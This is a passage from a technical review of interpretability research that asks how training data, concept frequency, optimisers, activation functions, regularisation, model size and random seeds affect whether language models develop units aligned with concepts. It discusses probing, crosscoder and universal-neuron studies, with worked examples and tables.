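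Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so success on the unambiguous tasks is weaker evidence of encoding than a probe's success on frozen activations. But Zhang and colleagues' probes also found most features after relatively little training text. The two studies suggest that a model encodes basic grammar after 10 to 100 million words and needs far more text before it relies more on grammar than on surface cues.

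This later change might mean that the concept becomes easier to extract from the activations, for example because it comes to depend on fewer units. Zhang and colleagues expected such an effect to make codelength keep improving after probing accuracy had levelled off, but the two curves had nearly the same shape. They warned that this result does not rule out the effect, since most of the change in codelength came from the final probe's errors on the labels, not from the probe's complexity. Neither study examined individual units, so the preference could also have arisen without any change in how many units carry the concept.

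### Storing passages or learning features

A model trained for many passes on little text can lower its loss by memorising passages. Suppose the passages are combinations of 1,000 recurring patterns. If there are only 100 passages, the model can reproduce them by storing 100 items, which is fewer than the 1,000 patterns. With a million passages, it would have to store a million items, but there would still be only 1,000 patterns to learn. In 2023, Henighan and colleagues found that a toy network stored individual examples when its training set was small and learned features when the set was large.

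The perplexities of the MiniBERTas fit this account. Among the three models selected for 1 million words, those allowed to train longer did worse on held-out text, and the same is true for 10 million words. For 1 billion words, the order is reversed, with the lowest perplexity in the model that could process up to 127 million sequences and the highest in the one limited to 32 million. Extra updates apparently help as long as there is enough new text to learn from. But three selected models per size are too few to test this, and perplexity alone doesn't show what the models stored.

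If a model memorises its training text, some units may respond to particular passages instead of a general concept. A single-unit probe tested on new sentences would score those units near chance. When a study trains every model on the same number of tokens, a model with less distinct text sees that text repeated more often. It could therefore lack a unit for a concept even if its text contained many examples of that concept. The study would correctly find that the amount of distinct text matters, but the reason would be that repetition encouraged memorisation.

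### How often a concept occurs

The total amount of text is only a rough guide to how much a model can learn about one concept. On BLiMP, nearly all improvement on agreement came between 1 million and 10 million words, while questions and relative clauses with words like "who" and "what" needed up to 100 million. Zhang and colleagues suggested that agreement is easier because it is very common and usually involves words that are close together.

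Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured the role of frequency directly, using facts such as which instrument a musician plays. They studied two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. For each of about 25 relations, they tested whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's computation from the subject to the answer:

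o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the activation vector for the subject, say Miles Davis, o is the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet", and β is a scaling factor for the relation. They calculated W and b from eight examples. They then tested the map by using it to edit the subject's vector, to try to make the model give another answer, such as "guitar". The relation's causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

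The score correlated more strongly with how often subjects and answers had occurred together in the training text (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). The average score exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The larger models needed fewer occurrences, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size.

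These thresholds suggest how more text could add linear representations. At the study's earliest OLMo-7B checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens of training, a pair had to occur once every 41 million tokens to reach 1,000 occurrences. After 2 trillion tokens, once every 2 billion was enough. Frequent relations already had high scores at the early checkpoint, after 10,000 of about 409,000 updates, so the number of updates alone can't explain when a linear map appears.

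A model can also store facts without having a good linear map for them. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the edits worked in only 44% of cases. Stars had appeared with their constellations only about 21 times on average in the training text. The model evidently stored the information in a form that the map could not capture. More occurrences might have made that form linear. If so, extra text would have changed how the model encoded facts it already stored.

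The evidence is correlational because Merullo and colleagues did not add or remove any text. Common facts may also be simpler or appear in more varied sentences. The study counted every occurrence the model processed, so its counts can't be used to tell whether 1,000 copies of one sentence would have the same effect as 1,000 different sentences. The linear maps also use the whole activation vector, so a relation with a perfect map may have no unit of its own.

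### Following features through a training run

Researchers come closer to units when they track features over checkpoints. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would create a problem, since autoencoders with different seeds find different features even in the same model. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of features for several checkpoints at once:

f = ReLU(Σ W_c x_c + b) and x̂_c = D_c f + a_c

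The vector x_c holds the activations at checkpoint c, and the sum runs over all checkpoints. All checkpoints share the feature list f, but each has its own matrix D_c for reconstructing its activations. If a feature's column in D_c is close to zero, that checkpoint does not use the feature's direction.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million training tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level until the last checkpoint at 286 billion. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint, then divided the size of that effect by the total over all three checkpoints.

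| What activates the feature in Pythia | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, agreement depended largely on features for particular words and word pieces. More general grammatical features took over later, some of them after accuracy had stopped rising. In BLOOM, several single-language features gave way to features shared between languages. But the number of features shared between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens. It was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints.

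The shares measure a feature's effect on agreement, so a share of zero doesn't prove that the feature was absent. Pythia may have encoded prepositions at 1 billion tokens without using them to choose a verb. Bayazit and colleagues also acknowledge that their feature labels are partly subjective, that their method only approximates the effect of removing a feature, and that features from early checkpoints are harder to interpret. That difficulty could make the early features look more like a collection of odd word detectors than they are.

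Two other studies of Pythia also place much of the change early in training. Using crosscoders, Ge, Shu and colleagues found that most features begin to form around a specific point and that more complex ones emerge later (*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, 2025). *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that features in two smaller Pythia models appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. That 1% is about 3 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens Pythia models train on, and it overlaps with the period in which the larger Pythia model learned agreement.

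By a later checkpoint, the model has trained on more text, received more updates and moved further along its learning-rate schedule, and checkpoints from a single run can't separate these causes. Testing whether another seed would produce the same features at the same time requires repeated runs, such as PolyPythias. A falling loss doesn't show when features form either. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that the overall geometry of activations in OLMo and Pythia went through distinct phases and sometimes reversed direction, while the loss fell almost steadily.

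None of the studies described here counts concept-aligned units at different training-set sizes. Crosscoders don't provide a count of concepts, because researchers fix the number of features in advance. Bayazit and colleagues used 16,384 for every model. Crosscoder features are also directions, not single units. The twelve MiniBERTas are publicly available, so researchers could search them for concept-aligned units with single-unit probes. If the count rose with the amount of text, they would still have to separate the effect of text from the effects of batch size, update limit and network size, which also differ among the models.

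## Do hyperparameters matter when prediction loss is equal?

The MiniBERTas differ in batch size, number of updates and network size, and each of these settings can also change how well a model predicts text. Perhaps that is the only way they matter. To state this idea precisely, write a probe's score for one training run as

score = f(loss) + d + chance

where f is the same curve for every run and d is what the hyperparameters contribute beyond their effect on prediction loss. If d is zero, runs with equal loss should encode a concept equally well, apart from chance.

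The answer may depend on the probe. In the worked example above, a rotation lowered only the best unit's score, so d could be zero for a full probe and large for a single-unit probe.

### Retraining the review model

Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, retrained the 4,096-unit review model that contained the sentiment unit, using many batch sizes and learning rates. They wanted to cut training time from a month to a few hours by dividing larger batches among up to 128 graphics cards. They tested each model with a logistic-regression probe on the film reviews in SST and IMDB.

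Larger batches mean fewer weight updates for the same text. One pass over the reviews took 72,600 updates with batches of 2,048 sequences, but 4,600 with batches of 32,768. Researchers often compensate by raising the learning rate in proportion to either the batch size or its square root. The original model used a rate of 0.0005 with batches of 128. A batch of 2,048 is 16 times as large, so the linear rule gives a rate of 0.008 and the square-root rule gives 0.002. Puri and colleagues tried both rules as well as two fixed rates. Training diverged under both rules with batches of 16,384 or more. Here are ten of the runs that did not diverge, in order of loss.

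| Batch size | Initial learning rate | Passes over the text | Bits per character | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.003 | 1 | 1.110 | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| 2,048 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1.130 | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| 8,192 | 0.003 | 1 | 1.132 | 89.5% | 91.4% |
| 32,768 | 0.003 | 3 | 1.132 | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| 8,192 | 0.004 | 1 | 1.133 | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| 32,768 | 0.003 | 1 | 1.218 | 87.1% | 87.9% |
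| 16,384 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1.254 | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 1 | 1.275 | 78.3% | 77.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 1 | 1.280 | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| 32,768 | 0.0005 | 1 | 1.380 | 75.2% | 74.8% |

Accuracy mostly follows loss. Four runs with batch sizes from 2,048 to 32,768 and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.004 reached losses between 1.130 and 1.133. Their accuracies agree to within one percentage point on each test. With batches of 32,768, training for three passes instead of one lowered the loss from 1.218 to 1.132 and raised accuracy by 3.0 points on SST and 2.5 on IMDB. Both runs used the same text, but the longer one had about three times as many updates and a different learning-rate schedule. That schedule would have brought the rate to zero after 100,000 updates, but the run stopped after 14,000, when the rate had fallen by only 14%.

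Accuracy differences of about one percentage point mean little in these results. Puri and colleagues also trained two models with the same batch size (1,024) and learning rate but different numerical precision. Their losses were nearly equal, at 1.104 and 1.108, but one model was 0.7 points better on SST and the other was 0.8 points better on IMDB. Among the good runs, loss is a poor guide to accuracy on SST. The 4,096-unit model with the lowest loss, 1.090, scored 90.6% on SST, while the original model scored about 92% with a loss of 1.12.

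Two of the poor runs, with losses of 1.275 and 1.280, fit the pattern less well. Both had very high learning rates set by the linear rule. The run at 1.280 scored 5.7 points lower on SST and 8.8 points lower on IMDB than the run at 1.254, and the gap in loss explains only part of this. Interpolating between the runs at 1.254 and 1.380, which both used the low learning rate of 0.0005, gives an expected accuracy at 1.280 of 83.1% on SST and 84.0% on IMDB. The actual run fell short of these figures by 3.7 and 6.4 points, and the run at 1.275 fell short by 5.1 and 6.9.

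A learning rate that is too high may therefore harm the encoding of sentiment more than it harms prediction. But Puri and colleagues apparently trained each setting only once, so some of the shortfall may be chance. Some may also come from the probe. They used scikit-learn's logistic regression, which penalises large weights by default. This penalty affects a model with small activations more, because the probe needs larger weights to use them.

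The probe had access to all 4,096 units, and Puri and colleagues gave no scores for single units. The accuracies in the table therefore don't show whether the sentiment unit survived, became noisier or never formed in the runs with very high learning rates.

### What an average loss can hide

Prediction loss is an average over all the text, so a concept that helps predict only a small share of the characters has little effect on it. Suppose encoding sentiment lowers the loss by 0.3 bits on 1% of the characters. A model that did not encode sentiment would have a loss only 0.003 bits per character higher, less than the difference between the two runs that differed only in numerical precision. Slightly better predictions elsewhere could make up for that, so two models with equal loss may encode different concepts.

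*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared how well models with almost identical losses, close to the lowest achievable, did on other tasks. Models kept improving on these tasks when training continued after the loss had levelled off. Models trained with a standard algorithm did better than models trained adversarially to the same loss, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Many settings of the weights reach the same loss, and the paper attributes such differences to implicit bias, the standard algorithm's tendency to find settings that transfer well to other tasks. D'Amour and colleagues also described how training can produce many equally good models, but they stressed that the choice among them can be arbitrary, whereas implicit bias would make it systematic.

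*LLMs on the Line* (2025) supports the opposite view. It fits power-law curves that relate a model's training or validation loss to its loss on other tests. The choice of pretraining data largely determined these curves, while model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect. So if two models are trained on the same data and reach the same loss, they seem to have nearly the same loss on other tests, even if their hyperparameters differ.

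Task scores are less predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance depends on pretraining loss in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found that the data closely fit a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

All three papers measure what models can do, but models with the same capabilities can have very different units. The settings most likely to affect the units are those that treat some directions in activation space differently from others, as the activation function and the optimiser can.

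### The activation function

The activation function is the non-linear function inside each feedforward layer. Many transformers use GeLU, which is approximately x·σ(1.7x) and acts on each unit separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the units of a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

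The softmax gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. A unit with a much larger input than the others keeps nearly all of it. For example, SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but SoLU turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is only a quarter as long. Spreading a concept over four units therefore weakens it much more than encoding it in one, which favors aligning concepts with units.

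With SoLU alone, models predicted only as well as ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after it, which rescales the whole activation vector to a standard size, and prediction recovered. Across sizes from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, most SoLU models had a loss within about 0.01 nats of the corresponding ordinary model. Total losses ranged from 1.6 to 3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The other hyperparameters were the same, so this is close to an ideal equal-loss comparison.

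To measure the effect on units, some of the researchers rated 60 units from each model without knowing which model each unit came from. They spent one or two minutes on each unit, looking at passages that strongly activated it, usually about 20. They marked the unit as interpretable if a single rule, such as "phrases about music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they marked about 35% of units in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%.

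With 60 units per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 9 points, so the gap in the 64-layer models could easily be due to chance. The 25-point gap across the four smaller sizes is more than five times its standard error, although this calculation ignores differences between raters and training seeds. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU did not produce the whole gain.

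Even so, the SoLU models may not contain more units that track a concept reliably. The raters saw only passages that activated a unit strongly, so a unit could pass the test and still respond weakly to many unrelated things. In a later note on the paper, Elhage and colleagues said this had made them more pessimistic about the measure, particularly when a design encourages strong activations to be interpretable. They also found evidence that SoLU hides some features. A feature spread over many units becomes very small after SoLU, but the LayerNorm enlarges it again, so the model can still use it. A single-unit probe with labelled examples would be a better test because its score also takes account of weak activations.

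### The optimiser

An optimiser can favour individual units even where the architecture does not. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest common optimiser, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch fastest. Adam, which developers use for most language models, rescales the step for each weight θⱼ separately:

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η·mⱼ/√vⱼ

Here η is the learning rate, mⱼ is a running average of the gradient for that weight, and vⱼ is a running average of the squared gradient. (The full rule also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.)

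Adam's update depends on the choice of axes. On the first step, mⱼ/√vⱼ is +1 or −1, so a gradient of (3, 1) makes Adam change both weights by the same amount. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (2.8, −1.4), and Adam then takes steps of equal size but opposite sign along the new axes. In the original axes, this changes only the first weight. SGD would take the same step in both cases.

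This matters most in the residual stream, where the architecture gives a model little reason to prefer particular axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, started from a puzzling observation by Tim Dettmers that a few coordinates there take extremely large values. They measured this with the kurtosis of each activation vector a:

kurtosis = mean of (aᵢ − ā)⁴ / [mean of (aᵢ − ā)²]²

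where ā is the average of the coordinates aᵢ. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates, the value was far higher. When Elhage and colleagues rotated the same activations at random, it fell to almost exactly 3.

They then tested other explanations. A version of LayerNorm that treats all directions alike did not reduce the kurtosis, and rotating the weights of the trained model hardly changed its loss, which is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from and write to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at each point. Both reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model,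 but the kurtosis of their residual streams stayed near 3.

In the model with a shared rotation, the extreme values remained in the axes the layers computed in, but with different rotations they almost disappeared. The alignment seems to arise when all layers work in the same axes, and a model can predict equally well without it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the most likely cause, but they did not train a model with a different optimiser.

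Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran that test on a model with 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD, even though the two models reached the same loss. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, but the extra training is unlikely to explain the difference, since excess kurtosis grew during training with Adam and never did with SGD. A reader replied that SGD does not oppose alignment with the axes, but that a random direction is very unlikely to coincide with one. If so, switching from Adam to SGD partway through training would leave the alignment in place.

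A few coordinates can produce high kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and one has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. An extreme coordinate also may not track anything a person would recognise. So the experiments show that the optimiser can change how activations line up with the axes at equal loss, but they don't show that Adam produces more concept-aligned units. Single-unit probes on models like those Caples and Neuhaus trained could test this directly.

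Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices. It takes the running average of the gradient for a matrix, M, and decomposes it as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which give the strength of each direction. Muon's step is approximately UVᵀ, so it moves equally far in every direction. If one rotates the axes with a matrix R, M becomes RM and the step becomes RUVᵀ, which is the original step in the new axes. In its basic form, then, Muon has no preference for single coordinates, and one would expect less alignment in a residual stream trained only with Muon. Some variants could bring the preference back. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes one that adapts the learning rate for each unit and normalises the rows of the matrix.

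The published comparisons of Muon and Adam measure properties other than concept-aligned units. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that weight matrices trained with Muon have nearly equal singular values, while those trained with Adam have uneven ones. Most of Muon's speed advantage came from the feedforward layers and two of the attention matrices. The paper also argues that Muon is better at learning rare associations. If so, a model trained with Muon might encode a rare concept after training on less text, but along a direction that doesn't match any unit.

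Muon may also have a disadvantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) argues that it lacks SGD's bias towards simple solutions. In one experiment, small transformers trained with SGD on five variants of a synthetic task could solve an unseen sixth, but those trained with Muon could not. The paper argues that Adam lacks the bias too, because a simplified form of Adam behaves exactly like a simplified form of Muon in one type of linear network. Huh and colleagues relied on a simplicity bias when they argued that large models converge. If the optimiser can remove that bias, models trained with different optimisers may converge less than their argument suggests.

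### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update, so a weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps offsetting the shrinkage. It acts like an L2 penalty, which does not change when the weights are rotated. For example, the weights (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a sum of squares of about 1, so weight decay favours neither. In layers where the architecture has no preferred axes, weight decay alone therefore does not push a model to represent a concept in a single unit.

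Weight decay may make concepts easier to extract even when prediction loss is equal. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that linear probes tend to be more accurate at every layer on models pretrained with higher weight decay, though a slight increase sometimes left accuracy unchanged or lowered it a little. The paper concludes that higher weight decay makes information more linearly accessible. This result concerns directions rather than single units. Weight decay can also affect prediction loss, so the trend alone does not show that d differs from zero.

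Dropout sets each unit to zero with some probability at every training step and scales up the remaining activations to compensate. This should discourage a model from relying on any one unit. In the worked example above, one noisy unit predicts a concept with 97.7% accuracy. Spreading the concept over 16 units gives the same accuracy without dropout. If dropout removes each unit 10% of the time, the single unit's average accuracy falls to 92.9%, because the later layers do no better than chance when it is missing. The sum of the 16 units is still 97.0% accurate, because usually only one or two of them are missing.

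This suggests that dropout favours codes that spread a concept over many units, which would lower the best unit's score. But training with dropout could also produce several full copies of the unit, and a single-unit probe would then score as well as before. Lecomte and colleagues' analysis even suggests the opposite effect, because noise in the units can push a concept towards a single unit, as an L1 penalty does. None of the studies described here varied dropout, so these are only predictions about its effect on concept-aligned units.

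### Model size

Larger models usually reach a lower loss, so most comparisons between sizes don't hold loss equal. When Puri and colleagues doubled the width of the review model to 8,192 units, the loss fell to 1.038 bits per character and accuracy on SST rose to 93.8%. The higher accuracy could come from the lower loss, the extra units or both. They also trained models with 256 and 1,024 units but reported only their training curves, so it is unclear whether a small review model would have a sentiment unit.

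Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual units in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 concepts with probes limited to between 1 and 256 units. They scored each probe with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall R (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

On average, larger models needed fewer units to represent a concept. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Representations of some simple text properties, similar to capitalisation, were most concentrated in the smallest models.

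Gurnee and colleagues suggest two processes behind this. Models may learn concepts in order of how much each reduces the loss, so that even small models have the common ones and only large models have room for the rare ones. A unit for a broad concept may also split into several units for narrower ones. For example, a small model might have one unit for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate units for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Elhage and colleagues saw such splitting in their SoLU models, where a small model had a unit for hexadecimal numbers and a larger one instead had units for particular hexadecimal characters.

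Splitting a concept across several units can make a probing score misleading. Suppose one unit in a small model responds to all words in capitals and to nothing else, so its F1 is 1. In a larger model, four units each respond to a different quarter of these words. Each has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. If a study recorded only the best unit's score, the larger model would seem to represent the concept less well, even though it makes finer distinctions.

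A single unit can also matter less in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues found units that were active almost only in French text. Setting one of these units to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model has about 524,000 units in its feedforward layers, compared with 12,000 in the smaller one, and presumably represents French in many of them.

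Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied individual units without fitting a probe. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), they recorded when each feedforward unit was active in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a unit is either exactly zero or active. They called a unit a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time those tokens appeared. Most detectors responded to variants of one word, such as different capitalisations.

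Larger models had more token detectors, and the largest had 5,351. But in some of its early layers, more than 70% of units stayed inactive across over 20 million tokens of varied text. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, so when a model has many units, some of those patterns can each have their own. Later layers have to represent far more concepts than they have units. This supports the view that greater capacity produces dedicated units, but mainly for simple properties such as word identity.

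Other units, which were active only at certain positions in the text regardless of its content, were rarer in larger models. Ten units in the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model together covered every position. The larger models had no such sets and encoded position less precisely. When Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model, position-specific units appeared after 300,000 batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000.

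The 350-million-parameter OPT model did not fit the trend. It had no permanently inactive units, and its units were less specific to a few tokens. This model applies LayerNorm after each attention and feedforward block, whereas the others apply it before. Voita and colleagues think this explains the difference, although one model isn't enough to confirm it. A researcher who compared only the 125- and 350-million-parameter models could have attributed the difference to size.

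Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, asked whether units keep the same function as models grow. They trained transformers of four sizes on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and tested them on questions about who did what, when and where. They selected units whose activations distinguished one role, such as the agent who performs an action, from the others. They then set these units' weights to zero, fine-tuned the model on the questions and measured how its F1 for that role changed. The table also gives the overall F1 of a probe that could adjust each token's input vector while the rest of the transformer stayed frozen.

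| Transformer parameters | Overall F1 of the probe | Change for agents without agent units | Change for times without time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 36.4% | −2.9 points | −2.4 points |
| 3.2 million | 39.6% | −1.9 points | −4.9 points |
| 18.9 million | 43.6% | +1.9 points | −2.4 points |
| 56.7 million | 44.7% | +14.4 points | −4.9 points |

As model size increased, the probe found more information about roles, but removing the agent units went from slightly hurting task performance to improving it. Griffiths and Musolesi concluded that larger models represent agents in a more distributed way and that the selected units come to interfere with the task. They described the time units as important at all four sizes.

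The evidence for the time units is very weak. Every score for times is a multiple of 1/41 and every score for agents is a multiple of 1/104, which suggests that the test included 41 questions about times and 104 about agents. If so, a drop of 2.4 points for times is one question and a drop of 4.9 points is two, while the losses for agents in the two smallest models are three questions and two. The only large change is a gain of 14.4 points, or 15 questions, on agents, and it comes from one fine-tuning run of a model that had scored 9.6% on agents before the units were removed.

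The result for agents has better support from other models. Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test with five seeds on two GPT-2 models and three Pythia models, using randomly chosen units as a control. Removing the agent units again did less harm in larger models. These models have between 70 and 410 million parameters and differ in loss as well as size, so the smaller harm could be due to either better prediction or greater width and depth.

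## How far do repeated training runs agree?

Before attributing a difference between two models to their size or optimiser, a researcher has to know how much models differ when only the training seed changes. The answer depends on what she compares, since two runs can predict text equally well and encode the same grammar but have few matching units.

### Single units

Unit numbers mean nothing across runs, so researchers match units by what they respond to. They run the same text through both models and record every unit's activation at each token. For a unit with activation a in one model and a unit with activation b in the other, they calculate the Pearson correlation

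ρ = mean of (a − ā)(b − b̄) / (s_a · s_b)

where ā and b̄ are the average activations and s_a and s_b the standard deviations. The correlation is 1 if the two units always rise and fall in proportion. A unit's best match is the unit in the other model with the highest correlation.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 Medium models trained with different seeds. They used 100 million tokens of varied text to compare each of the 98,304 feedforward units in one model with every such unit in the other four, almost 10 billion pairs for each of the four models.

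With so many candidates, a high correlation needs a baseline. Sampling noise is not the main problem. If the tokens were independent, the luckiest of 98,304 unrelated units would still correlate at less than 0.001. But both models encode much of the same information, so even a random mixture of units in one model will correlate somewhat with a given unit in the other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them, and searched these mixtures for the best match as well. A unit's excess correlation is

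average over the other models of (best match among units − best match among mixtures)

If runs agreed only up to a rotation, real units would match no better than mixtures, and the excess would be near zero.

In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found 1,253 units with an excess correlation above 0.5, about 1.3% of the total, and called them universal neurons. The proportion was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The researchers suggested that larger models may share fewer units, but size alone can't explain these figures, because Pythia-160M is closer in size to GPT-2 Small than to GPT-2 Medium.

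The count also depends on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) varied the threshold for five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training.

| Updates | Units with excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
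| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 increases the share almost fivefold, whereas training three times as long increases it by only about a fifth. The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because Nandan and colleagues used 5 million tokens and compared the reference model with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four. More than 80% of the units shared at one checkpoint were still shared at the next.

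A strict threshold can miss units that track the same concept. Suppose a unit in each of two runs has the activation c + noise, as in the worked example above, with noise that is independent between the runs. At a noise level of 0.5, each unit classifies the concept with 97.7% accuracy, and the two correlate at 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. At a noise level of 0.7, each still reaches 92.3% accuracy, but their correlation falls to 0.67. If random mixtures reach a correlation of 0.2, the excess is then 0.47, so the pair doesn't count as shared at a threshold of 0.5.

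A rotation lowers the correlation further. If the noise level is 0.5 and the second run spreads the concept over sixteen units, the best-matching unit has a correlation of only 0.4, even though a probe on all the units would do equally well on both runs. So a low share of matching units does not show that the runs encode different concepts.

### What the shared units respond to

To find out what activates the shared units, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, for instance whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a unit's activation the label explains:

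1 − [(1 − β)·σ₀² + β·σ₁²] / σ²

Here β is the share of tokens with the label, σ² is the variance of the activation over all tokens, and σ₀² and σ₁² are its variances over tokens without and with the label. The result is 1 if the label fully determines the activation and 0 if the label explains none of its variance. A single-unit probe works in the opposite direction, predicting the label from the activation.

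| Family | What activates the units | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | One word or word piece | First two layers |
| Letters | One letter and tokens that begin with it | As for single words |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | A token's place in the text | The first few layers |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular depth |
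| Meaning | Topics such as medicine, or places in one country | Not specified |

Units for 18 of the 26 letters passed the threshold. Several families are clearly concept-aligned, including units for plurals, the concept that number units in LSTMs track. But many shared units respond to something much simpler, such as a single word.

The number of shared units also exceeds the number of shared functions, because models often contain near-duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 units that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Their method lets several units in one model match the same unit in another, so duplicates can all count as shared. Of the explanations they considered for the duplication, they favoured two. Similar units may average out one another's errors, or they may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones.

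Units can also have similar effects in different runs. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each unit's outgoing weights by the matrix that turns the final vector into word probabilities, which shows approximately which words the unit makes more or less likely. In all five GPT-2 Medium models, units that promote a particular set of words became common in the second half of the layers, but near the last layer, units that suppress such a set were more common. This analysis counts units at each depth rather than matching them individually, so it can reveal agreement that matching misses.

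Shared units may matter more for prediction than other units. When Nandan and colleagues set the shared units to zero, the model's predictions changed a lot, especially when the units were in the first layer. They also report that zeroing all the other units changed little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the feedforward units are nearly useless, which is hard to believe. They mention "control" units in their methods section, so they may have zeroed only a sample of the other units. In that case, the comparison depends on how many units they zeroed and in which layers.

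### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder could find features that two runs share even if each run spreads them over different units. But features are harder to compare across runs than within one model, where they are directions in the same space and a researcher can compare them by cosine. Two runs have no common axes, so she has to match features by how their activations correlate on the same text, as with units. Some of the mismatch will come from the autoencoders, so she also needs the single-model baseline described earlier.

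*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a baseline that compares autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds. The paper pairs their features, then applies SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which finds the weighted combinations of features in each set that correlate most strongly. An autoencoder compared with itself scores 1. Two autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M with different seeds scored 0.376 on average when compared on the same layer. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, the score was 0.73 when several features were allowed to match the same one.

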